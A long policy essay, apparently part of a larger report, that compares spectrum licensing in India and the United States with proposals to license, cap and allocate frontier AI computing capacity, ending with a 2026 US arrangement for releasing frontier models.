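Etisalat wrote off about $827 million on its Indian business and left the country. Telenor, which had tens of millions of Indian customers, paid Rs 4,018 crore to win back spectrum in six regions, according to The Hindu. A few years later, Bharti Airtel took over Telenor's Indian business without paying cash for it. The Russian company Sistema bought back spectrum in eight regions in 2013 and later merged its Indian business into a local rival. Fierce competition would probably have driven out some of these companies anyway, so the judgment did not cause all of their final losses.

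The government gained little from the re-auction at first. DNA's *2G auction ends in damp squib* noted that the government's promise to refund the 2008 fees could cancel out nearly all the proceeds. Loop Telecom, which did not bid again, sued for the return of about Rs 1,455 crore, but the Supreme Court refused in 2022 because Loop had benefited from the unlawful award.

Telenor and Sistema notified India of possible claims under investment treaties, which let foreign investors seek compensation from a government through arbitration. A Mauritius company that had invested in Loop began an arbitration, and in 2019 the Delhi High Court refused to stop it. Investors can argue that they relied on licenses the government had issued, and India can answer that a treaty does not protect a license obtained illegally.

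The Court might have done less damage by canceling only the ineligible companies' licenses and letting eligible companies keep theirs if they paid a price set by auction. This would have recovered much of the windfall and kept their networks running, but it would also have let companies profit from having jumped the queue. None of the six newcomers that CAG examined had met its build-out duties by the end of 2009, so canceling the licenses then would have disrupted far fewer customers than canceling them in 2012 did.

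### Acquittals and appeals

Raja resigned in November 2010 and went on trial with company executives and others. In December 2017 Judge O.P. Saini acquitted all the accused, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) and the agency that handles money-laundering cases appealed in March 2018, according to Business Standard's *Delhi HC to hear appeal on 2G spectrum case tomorrow*.

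The acquittals do not contradict the 2012 judgment. An award can be arbitrary, and therefore unlawful, without proof beyond reasonable doubt that anyone committed a crime. The Supreme Court had told the trial judge to decide the criminal case without regard to the Court's findings.

The appeals have moved slowly. The CBI's lawyer once asked for an earlier hearing, arguing that India might soon face many treaty arbitrations, but the judge refused, according to Scroll.in. The Delhi High Court admitted the CBI's appeal only in March 2024 (ThePrint's *Delhi HC admits CBI's appeal challenging acquittal of A Raja, others*). In February 2025 the agency told the court that the appeal was "ripe for hearing" (Rediff's *Appeal against 2G acquittals 'ripe for hearing', CBI tells HC* (2025)).

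### Satellite spectrum without an auction

India's Telecommunications Act 2023 makes auctions the normal way to assign spectrum but lets the government assign it administratively for listed uses, including defense, disaster management, weather forecasting and several satellite services. Satellite companies can often share frequencies by aiming narrow beams at different places or coordinating their satellites, so the government does not need to choose one winner.

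The Act leaves some legal doubt because the 2012 judgment rested on the constitution's guarantee of equality, which an ordinary law cannot override. In 2024 the government asked the Supreme Court to clarify that spectrum could sometimes be assigned without an auction, but a court official refused to accept the application. Still, the government has a good defense in the advisory opinion if it treats similar companies alike.

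The mobile operators Jio and Airtel objected that satellite companies could compete for their urban customers without buying spectrum at auction, but in March 2025 both agreed to distribute Starlink's service. That May, TRAI recommended that satellite companies pay 4 percent of their adjusted revenue each year, with a minimum charge. Companies with satellites in low orbits, such as Starlink, would also pay Rs 500 a year for each urban customer. Such a company with Rs 1,000 crore in adjusted revenue and a million urban customers would owe Rs 40 crore on its revenue and Rs 50 crore for its customers. Unlike an upfront fee, these charges are likely to raise prices.

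The department preferred 5 percent and no urban charge, but in December 2025 TRAI stood by its proposal. TRAI's advice does not bind the government, so the department that set the 2008 fee still has a large say in what satellite companies pay.

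## Checking whether computing capacity can be licensed like spectrum

India exempted satellite services from spectrum auctions partly because satellite companies can often share frequencies. AI companies that run short of computing capacity can also order more chips. Radio regulators never had to ration something that could be manufactured, so only part of their experience applies to frontier compute.

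### Spectrum and compute side by side

| Property | Radio spectrum | Frontier compute |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural | Manufactured |
| Total supply | Fixed, though better equipment makes more of it usable | Growing two- to threefold a year |
| Durability | Does not wear out | Newer chips overtake older ones within a few years |
| Ownership | Government control, with private rights of use | Mostly private property |
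| Location | A license covers one area | Chips cross borders, and customers can use them from abroad |
| Source of harm | Signals that interfere with other signals | What people and AI agents do with the models |
| Measuring use | Receivers can detect a transmission | Outsiders can estimate size and power, but not purpose |

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). Their research group, Epoch AI, puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. These figures cover only new chips. Installed capacity has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and grew 2.6-fold in a single recent year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one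 year*. At those rates, installed capacity grows tenfold in about two to two and a half years. The FCC has no comparable source of new spectrum and mostly has to move existing users to free a band.

Chips also lose value much faster than frequencies. Epoch AI finds that about four years after a generation of Nvidia chips is introduced, that generation and older ones tend to supply less than half of the total computing power of Nvidia chips. A company that leaves chips idle therefore loses money, whereas EchoStar's licenses gained value while it made little use of them. Under a cap, companies could still warehouse permits to run chips, because permits do not become obsolete.

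Unlike a license to transmit in Ohio, a chip can be used in Malaysia too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Stewart (2026), in an earlier *Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chips are harder to hide or move once a company has installed them in a large data center.

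A data center's owner and user may be different companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user. Lawmakers would have to decide which of them needs the license, as the FCC had to decide who is responsible for following its rules when spectrum is leased.

Radio stations can ruin each other's signals without doing anything wrong, whereas data centers may compete for electricity but don't spoil each other's calculations. The danger comes from the models, and using a dangerous model can be cheap. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A license for large stocks of chips would not cover someone spending $1,000. Revoking a license also achieves less than in radio, because shutting down a developer's chips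 does not erase copies of its models elsewhere.

### Choosing what to count

Use is harder to monitor in a data center than in CBRS, because outsiders can't easily tell whether chips are being used to train a model or serve customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job and that auditors check the logs. They concede that the basic version would fail against companies determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

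Even if logs are accurate, someone has to classify the work they record. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of work that makes AI more capable, which a regulator could use to restrict that work. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Classification is easier for the FCC when it allocates a band, because a television broadcast is very different from a taxi dispatcher's call.

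The unit of measurement also matters, because a cap in megawatts would not limit gains in computing per megawatt. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time, according to Epoch AI. Its computing capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose over the same year from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million, so each megawatt supported about 40 percent more computing at the end of the year than at the start.

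A cap on operations per second would also have missed some of the growth in capacity to run AI agents, which Li finds grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chips have to fetch the model's numbers from memory for each new token. Faster memory can therefore speed up the answers even if the chips calculate no faster.

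### Why operations are a weak measure of capability

Regulators have had good reasons to use the number of training operations as a trigger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that developers can estimate this number before training and others can verify it afterward. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, a period in which models improved greatly.

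President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and California uses the same number to define a frontier model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence against relying on this number in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

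A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips if each has a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent of that speed. An H100 is roughly that fast, so the run would occupy less than 2 percent of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. A cap on a large company's total capacity would have to be extremely tight to prevent such a run.

Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability. The law journal article cites research estimating that they improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training compute would. If that pace lasted three years, or four doublings, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with one-sixteenth of the compute, which is about 2,000 chips running for 90 days. To keep covering models of that ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to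 about 6 × 10^24 operations, which would bring in many more developers.

Developers also improve models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to Radar Digital, three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text about equally well after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. This is a reason to count the compute used in every stage of training, as the EU's AI Act does, although that total still does not correct for better algorithms.

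backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in those, a developer might still need about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. That would leave regulators some time, since few organizations can assemble 32,000 advanced chips unnoticed. It would not make a fixed threshold reliable for long.

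### Physical shortages and how long they last

AI companies face shortages today, starting with advanced chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year, and that customers were still asking for more.

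Memory is another bottleneck, especially for AI agents that work through long documents or large amounts of code. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the capacity to run models of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows roughly tenfold. If both trends lasted another year, demand per unit of capacity would almost triple. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows the size of the models behind today's demand.

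Electricity is harder to assess. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts AI's share of American electricity at 1.6 percent in 2024, rising to 7.2 percent in 2028 on a high projection. It concludes that hardware, rather than energy, was the limit in 2024, because AI's electricity could have produced 44,500 tokens per person per day and people used only about 125. That inference is weak because AI systems had already consumed the electricity, so the hardware to use it must have existed. Grid connections are the more pressing shortage, since a country can generate enough power overall while a new data center waits years for a substation or transmission line.

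Companies can relieve all of these shortages by building more, so Evans calls the present situation transitory in *Ways to think about token pricing*. Evans expects a trillion dollars or more of spending on data centers and attributes the shortage of early 2026 to sudden demand from software development. But Evans also says the market has been short of capacity since 2022. Demand may continue to exceed supply for years, even though no single bottleneck is permanent.

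Litowitz and colleagues recall that in 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over ten years, and all five did. Had the bet run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of them. Simon's argument that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity could be right in general and still be a poor guide to prices in a particular decade. A government therefore should not build a permanent rationing scheme on the evidence of a shortage, nor should it rule one out because shortages usually end.

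### Scarcity created by law

The best argument for comparing compute with spectrum is that a government could make compute permits scarce by law, by capping the total, even without a physical shortage. Emission permits work this way. In 1990 Congress limited sulfur dioxide from power plants and issued allowances that added up to the limit, although no physical limit had restricted how much the plants could emit.

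Suppose a government caps capacity at 100 units, and four companies want to run 60, 40, 30 and 20 units. That adds up to 150, so someone has to decide who gives up 50. If the government cuts every company by a third, it protects their existing shares and leaves nothing for a fifth company. If it sells permits, the largest company may buy more than it needs in order to keep rivals small. The government would face the same questions as in assigning radio licenses, from who may apply to whether a winner may resell.

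The number of radio licenses also depends partly on regulation. Physics determines how signals interfere, but the FCC can make room for more users by lowering power limits, as it did in the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS).

The comparison with emissions is weaker when it comes to harm, because the harm from compute depends on how it is used. Twice as much sulfur dioxide does roughly twice as much damage, at least in the same place, so capping the tons limits the damage. But one block of chips may run a drug-discovery program while an identical block runs a cyberattack. A compute cap can slow AI development as a whole, but restricting dangerous uses specifically also requires rules about use.

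### The case against licensing something companies can make

High chip prices lead manufacturers to build factories, but high spectrum prices cannot create more frequencies. A binding cap on computing capacity would block that increase in supply. If another unit of capacity would cost $30 to provide and a customer would pay $50 for it, the cap prevents a gain of $20, and the right to run one unit becomes worth about $20 to its holder. Existing holders then have a reason to lobby against raising the cap.

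Permits can lose their value when competitors are able to operate without them, as happened with New York's taxis. The city limited the number of taxi permits, called medallions, in 1937 and issued almost no new ones for decades. By 2013 a medallion cost more than $1 million, and many owners had borrowed heavily to buy one. Ride-hailing companies then brought in tens of thousands of cars that did not need medallions, and the price collapsed. More efficient algorithms could similarly let developers train strong models with so little compute that they would not need a permit.

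A company can serve American customers from a data center in another country, which a broadcaster could not do with a local television signal. A cap that applied only in the United States would therefore push some construction abroad, where the American regulator could not inspect it. The United States now has unusual leverage because it hosts so much of the world's computing capacity, but a strict national cap would reduce that share.

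Supporters of a cap can reply that it is meant to restrict supply. If faster AI development creates a large enough risk, reducing that risk is worth losing the $20, just as a pollution limit can be worth the profit lost when a plant closes. This argument doesn't apply if a government only wants to relieve a shortage or favor smaller companies, because more chips would serve those aims better.

A government can also license compute without capping it, by giving a license to every company that meets the safety conditions. Drivers' licenses work this way. Incumbents could still gain if the conditions were expensive to meet, but a newcomer would not have to buy a license from a rival.

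### The legal basis

Federal law asserts government control over radio channels and lets license holders use but not own them. Companies buy chips as they buy other equipment, and no comparable American law makes using chips a privilege granted by the state. But a government can license something it does not own. Nuclear power plants need federal licenses because they are dangerous, and Congress could probably base a compute license on its power over interstate commerce. President Biden's executive order on AI was much more limited. It used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, and President Trump revoked it.

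Private ownership matters most if a cap would idle chips that companies already have. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices up. The Court distinguished this from a limit on production, even though both could cost a grower the same amount. Limiting how many chips a company may run is therefore legally safer than confiscating them, though an owner left with useless equipment could still sue. When Congress created sulfur dioxide allowances, it avoided a related problem by stating in the law that they are not property rights.

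The public trustee bargain does not fit compute well either, because an AI company has paid for its chips. It would fit better if permits under a cap were free, since each permit would be a gift worth its market price.

Rules about what a model may say would also be hard to justify by scarcity, because the Supreme Court declined to extend the scarcity argument of *Red Lion* to cable television in 1994 and to the internet in 1997. The argument would be even weaker if the government had created the scarcity itself by capping compute. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities can be justified by safety instead, although developers might still argue that particular testing or disclosure rules burden their speech.

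### Which lessons carry over

The physics of radio explains why spectrum licenses have local areas and power limits, and why CBRS has tiers. It also explains much of the trouble with holdouts, since a carrier needed particular areas and frequencies to complete its network. Compute permits measured in a single unit would be interchangeable, so a buyer refused by one seller could go to another, and a simpler auction than the FCC's would probably be enough.

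Other lessons from spectrum depend only on valuable licenses being scarce. Free compute permits would attract speculators, as the cellular lotteries did. Once a cap made licenses scarce, dominant companies would again have a reason to outbid newcomers, and large companies would again have a reason to bid through small ones. Without a cap, these motives would mostly disappear, because one company's license would not keep another from getting one.

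Enforcement problems can arise wherever a company has something to lose to a regulator. Even if every qualified applicant received a license, officials could use a vague duty against a disfavored AI company as easily as against a television network. A developer could also ask for waivers until little remained of an inconvenient condition, as Verizon did.

Build-out deadlines are the hardest spectrum-license condition to justify in a compute license. Companies already have good reason to run their chips, and a government that licensed compute because AI was advancing too quickly would be unlikely to order them to use more.

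## Choosing a method to allocate scarce computing capacity

Most AI companies get computing capacity by building it or by renting it at a negotiated price. A government needs another method only if it caps total capacity, owns the computers or restricts chip exports. Governments have already tried some methods for compute, while others exist only as proposals. Most resemble methods that radio regulators have used.

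### Private exchanges

A company that wants to rent chips usually asks a few cloud providers for quotes, so it cannot easily compare offers. Paul Milgrom, who helped design the FCC's first auctions, is planning a public market for compute through his company Auctionomics and the exchange builder OneChronos. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) explains that this market would use package bidding. A buyer could ask for an unbroken stretch of time, or offer slightly less for a larger number of older chips.

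Suppose a provider has one cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips and one of its older H100s. Company X would pay 100 for the B200s or 90 for the H100s. Company Y would pay 95 for the B200s and cannot use the H100s. If X books the B200s first, the H100s go unused and the total value is 100. An exchange that compares all the offers would give X the H100s and Y the B200s, for a total of 185.

The exchange would work like the secondary market in radio licenses, using auction rules to match buyers and sellers. It would affect who uses the chips but not limit how many there are. Salmon doubts that the industry could raise trillions of dollars without a market where investors can hedge their risks, yet companies have been spending heavily on data centers without one. In September 2025 the partners hinted that the launch was close but gave no date.

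Smaller markets already operate. Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) advertises an auction of H100 capacity by the week, in which companies submit sealed bids and winners pay what they bid. The seller also offers to buy back unused hours. There is also a market for used chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

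Futures fix a price today for a later date, but they would not allocate any chips. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rental prices from October 5. Each contract would cover 730 hours, about one chip for a month, and settle in cash. If the price rose from $3 to $4 an hour, the buyer would receive $730 but no computing time. A company can also protect itself against rising prices and still be stuck with capacity it no longer needs. To address this problem, Jasper Zhang, who runs the computing company Hyperbolic, proposes a resale market in EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026).

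CME missed its October date because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, had not approved the contracts, according to Campbell (*Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). CME's chief executive complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). The CFTC extended its review to November 9 and received more than 100 responses to its questions about compute derivatives (Srinivasan 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

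### Plan A: auctioned permits to build

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, which describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under Plan A, the participating countries cap their production of robots and computing hardware. Production can at most quadruple each year in the scenario, though a summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives the limit as one doubling a year. After three years, production would be 64 times its starting level under the first rule and 8 times under the second. The scenario's American cap for 2032 is equivalent to 5 billion H100s, about 3,000 times OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Plan A would therefore slow the growth of compute without requiring companies to give up the compute they already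 have.

Governments could auction freely tradable permits to build compute or robots and give the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares this to taxing capital and paying everyone a basic income. Companies would find it harder to avoid than an ordinary tax because they would have to pay before building, but a small group would still own the machines.

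Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments could police advanced chips. Only a few companies design or manufacture these chips, so the governments could order them to supply only licensed data centers, which inspectors from both countries would audit. Officials would find existing chips through sales records and the high power use of large data centers. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

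In a country with 10 million chips, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 150,000 unaccounted for, more than four times the 32,000 needed for the 90-day training run of 10^26 operations described earlier. By the project's calculations, however, a hidden program would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But according to the blog post, better chips and algorithms will eventually make such a deal unworkable, because a dangerous model might need only a few scattered machines.

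Regulators could also try to limit how many chips a company connects. But developers are learning to train models across distant sites with about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that this limit may quickly become ineffective. Ordinary computers could eventually become a loophole too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that if production of consumer chips were on track to roughly double, Plan A might extend permits to those chips or require designs that cannot train AI.

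The AI Futures Project later suggested dividing each company's compute by use, for the United States alone. *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of reserving at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes. A company with 1,000 units could then use 50 to make its models more capable, and one with 100 units could use 5. This resembles allocating radio bands by use. Officials would have no permits to award to favored companies, but the largest company would keep its lead.

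### Permits weighted by risk

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026), Christoph proposes capping only the compute used for "high-stakes" training runs. A regulator would define these runs by their size and by signs of what the model can do. It would auction permits measured in units of compute, and developers could trade them.

The number of permits a developer needs would depend on independent evaluations of its safeguards. For a training run that uses 100 units of compute, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150. If a permit costs $1 million, the second developer could save $70 million by improving its safeguards enough to match the first developer's multiplier.

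The multiplier also makes the total amount of training allowed under the cap depend on evaluators' judgments. A thousand permits would allow 1,250 units of training if every developer had a multiplier of 0.8, but only 667 if every developer had 1.5. Developers will lobby for better ratings. Comparative hearings had the same weakness because applicants shaped their proposals to fit the FCC's criteria. If every developer learns to earn 0.8, the ratings will no longer distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones, and the cap will allow 25 percent more training than the number of permits suggests.

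Christoph would enforce the system with random audits and rising penalties. If cheating saves a developer $10 million and auditors catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed $100 million to make cheating unprofitable. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split large runs into smaller ones to stay below the threshold.

### Free allowances for efficient computing

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to reduce the energy that AI uses and help smaller companies. They would leave training alone and limit the power used for inference for customers. Large users would receive free allowances each year under the formula

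allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the amount of computing a company does, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per unit of output. The assistance factor is normally 1, but a regulator could raise it for clean energy or lower it for past violations or monopolistic behavior.

For example, if two companies each do 100 units of computing and the benchmark is 0.9 units of power per unit of computing, each receives 90 allowances. The more efficient company needs 0.7 units of power per unit of computing, or 70 in total, so it can sell 20 allowances. The other needs 1.1, or 110 in total, so it has to buy 20. Companies could also save allowances for later years, and any company that used more power than its allowances covered would pay a heavy penalty.

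The paper proves that companies in its model would do less computing. Without allowances, each unit costs *a* for electricity and other expenses. With them, each unit also uses up permission that the company could have sold for *b*, so the full cost is *a* + *b*. The most profitable amount of computing falls

from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

where *k* describes how quickly extra computing improves performance. If *k* and *a* are both 1 and *b* is 3, the amount falls from 1 to 0.5.

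But the proof treats each company's allowances as fixed, while the proposal bases them on output. A company that cut its computing could receive fewer allowances later, which weakens its reason to cut. If both companies in the example doubled their output, they would receive 360 allowances in total instead of 180. The scheme rewards efficiency but does not cap total power use unless the regulator keeps tightening the benchmark.

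It is also unclear whether small companies would benefit. Bornstein and Bedi expect efficient newcomers to earn money by selling allowances, but they report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. If large companies have the newest chips and the best engineers, they may be the ones with allowances to sell.

### Selling ten blocks of compute

A government that auctions permits also has to decide whether to limit each company's holdings, as the FCC did with its spectrum cap. Suppose it sells ten identical blocks, and every winner pays the highest losing bid for each block. Four companies bid what the blocks are worth to them:

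| Company | Most blocks it can use | Value of each block |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 5 |

Without a limit, A wins eight blocks and B wins two. The highest losing bid is B's bid of 8 for a third block. If no company may buy more than four, A and B win four each and C wins two. The highest losing bid is then C's bid of 6.

| | No limit | Limit of four blocks |
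|---|---|---|
| Blocks won | A 8, B 2 | A 4, B 4, C 2 |
| Price per block | 8 | 6 |
| Total value | 80 + 16 = 96 | 40 + 32 + 12 = 84 |
| Government revenue | 80 | 60 |
| A's profit | 80 − 64 = 16 | 40 − 24 = 16 |
| B's profit | 16 − 16 = 0 | 32 − 24 = 8 |

The limit reduces value by 12 and revenue by 20. A's profit does not fall, because A pays less for each of its four blocks. The loss may still be worthwhile if C's presence gives customers lower prices or more choice, benefits the table does not include.

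Resale can undo the limit. A would pay up to 10 for another block, so it can buy C's two blocks and two of B's for between 8 and 10 each. A then holds eight blocks and B holds two, and the total value returns to 96. The government still receives only 60, and C makes a profit without running any of the chips.

If companies expect this, C and D would bid nearly 8 for blocks they could resell at 8, so the auction could raise close to 80. The limit would then do almost nothing except give C and D a reason to speculate.

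If the limit also applies to resale, A and B cannot buy C's blocks because they already hold the maximum. D values the blocks less than C does, so no trade occurs and the result stays at 84. The limit also has to cover rented capacity. Otherwise A could rent C's blocks instead of buying them, much as DISH tried to gain spectrum through Northstar and SNR.

### Merit review in public programs

Some governments give researchers and companies computing time based on their proposals, much as the FCC awarded licenses through comparative hearings. The United States does this through a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024 with donated and government-owned computing capacity. The foundation announced the first 35 projects that May, and the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams by 2025.

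EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, uses several queues. Companies can ask for about 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) or up to 50,000 through simplified reviews designed to take days. Scientists who want much larger amounts need a full peer review, which takes months. An allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours is less than a thousandth of the 69 million in the 90-day training run on 32,000 chips.

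The IndiaAI Mission provides more than 38,000 chips at subsidized rates and reserves large blocks of them for developers of Indian models. It invited proposals in January 2025 and chose its first winner, Sarvam AI, in April. Sarvam received 4,096 H100s for six months, about 18 million GPU-hours. By September the mission had chosen 12 of 506 proposals, or 2.4 percent.

Merit review suits these programs because a university studying crop diseases could not outbid an AI company, even if its work would benefit the public more. The stakes are also smaller than in broadcasting, since an award lasts months instead of being renewed for decades. But with 42 proposals for every winner, many finalists are probably too close in merit to rank, so a lottery among them could work just as well.

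Delay does more harm in computing than in radio. If reviewers take six months and a generation of chips is competitive for three years, the wait uses up a sixth of the chips' useful life. It is sensible to review small requests quickly and large ones carefully, as EuroHPC does, provided applicants cannot split a large project into many small requests.

### Quotas by country

In 1928, Congress required the Federal Radio Commission to divide stations, frequencies and power equally among five regional zones. The zones differed greatly in area, so an equal share served a compact eastern zone much better than the vast western one. Congress repealed the rule in 1936.

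The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule created a similar system for advanced chips in January 2025. It placed no numerical limit on 18 close allies. Most other countries could import chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s in total through 2027, while countries under arms embargoes, including China, remained largely barred from importing them. Small buyers could import about 1,700 H100s a year without counting toward the national limit, and trusted data center companies could qualify for larger quotas of their own.

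The rule aimed to keep the most powerful AI systems in the United States and allied countries, which an auction could not have ensured. But a country's population, industry or security record could justify a different quota from its neighbor's, so every quota could cause a diplomatic dispute. Buyers would also have had reason to apply before others used up the national limit. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

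Quotas can also push restricted buyers to use chips more efficiently. Bornstein and Bedi point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built strong models cheaply while American export rules limited its access to the best chips. DeepSeek would have wanted to save money anyway, so the rules explain only part of its efficiency. But a government that uses quotas to hold back a rival should expect the rival to look for ways to need fewer chips.

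### Guaranteed and interruptible jobs

Like the CBRS band, large computing clusters have priority tiers. A customer can pay for guaranteed capacity or rent spare capacity at a discount, which the operator may take back. Amazon gives two minutes' warning before reclaiming spare capacity, and Google gives 30 seconds.

Training jobs can often tolerate interruptions because they save their progress. Suppose a job runs on 1,000 chips, which cost $3 an hour each with guaranteed access and $1.50 without it. If the job saves every two hours, an interruption loses an average of one hour's work, which costs $1,500 to repeat. The discount saves $36,000 a day, and the customer keeps most of this even after several interruptions. A hospital that needs an answer immediately should pay for guaranteed access.

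Interruptible computing could also relieve the shortage of grid connections. Salmon notes that data center operators promise 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. If they promised 99 percent, they could shut down for almost 88 hours a year when electricity was scarce, and utilities might approve larger sites.

A single operator can enforce priorities easily because it controls its own machines. A government that wanted priority across several companies, for example to run urgent medical research, would need a coordinator that all of them trusted. It would also have to charge for priority or define it narrowly, because otherwise every customer would have a reason to call its job urgent.

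### Which method suits which aim

A government should first decide whether it needs to limit compute. If it only wants to help universities or new companies, it can buy computing time for them without restricting anyone else. If it wants to slow AI development, an exchange or a priority system will not help, because both make it easier to use every chip.

| Main aim | Method | Closest radio precedent | Early sign of failure |
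|---|---|---|---|
| Put existing chips to their most valuable use | Private exchange | Resale and leasing of licenses | Most capacity still trades in private deals at different prices |
| Slow the growth of compute | Auctioned, tradable permits | License auctions | Permits cost almost nothing, or inspectors keep finding unlicensed chips |
| Leave room for smaller companies | Auction with a limit that covers resale and rental | Spectrum cap | Small winners soon rent their capacity to a large company |
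| Reward safer developers | Risk-weighted permits | Criteria in comparative hearings | Nearly every developer earns the best rating |
| Use less energy per computation | Free allowances tied to a benchmark | None close | Efficiency improves, but companies already beat the benchmark easily |
| Support research that cannot pay market prices | Merit review | Comparative hearings | Proposals look alike, and reviews take longer than projects can wait |
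| Keep chips away from a rival country | Export quota | Zone quotas of 1928 | Imports surge in neighboring countries |
| Meet urgent needs without idle reserves | Priority tiers | CBRS | Most jobs claim the top priority |

A government could also combine methods, for example by auctioning most permits, setting aside some for public research and letting operators interrupt low-priority jobs. But each exception gives companies another category to try to qualify for, so a regulator should add one only for an aim that the main method clearly fails to serve.

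A low price for compute permits could mean that the cap is too loose. Christoph recounts that the European Union issued too many carbon permits when it began trading them in 2005, and the price crashed. But a low price could also mean that developers have found ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips, in which case tightening the cap might achieve little.

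## Attaching conditions to licensed AI capacity

A government can attach conditions to a compute license no matter how it chooses the license holder. The United States has no law that licenses AI developers, but in 2026 federal officials began to influence when companies could release their strongest models, and to whom. Several states and the European Union have written duties into law, and AI companies and researchers have proposed stricter ones.

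### The US arrangement of 2026

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and officials help choose those partners. By its terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

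On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

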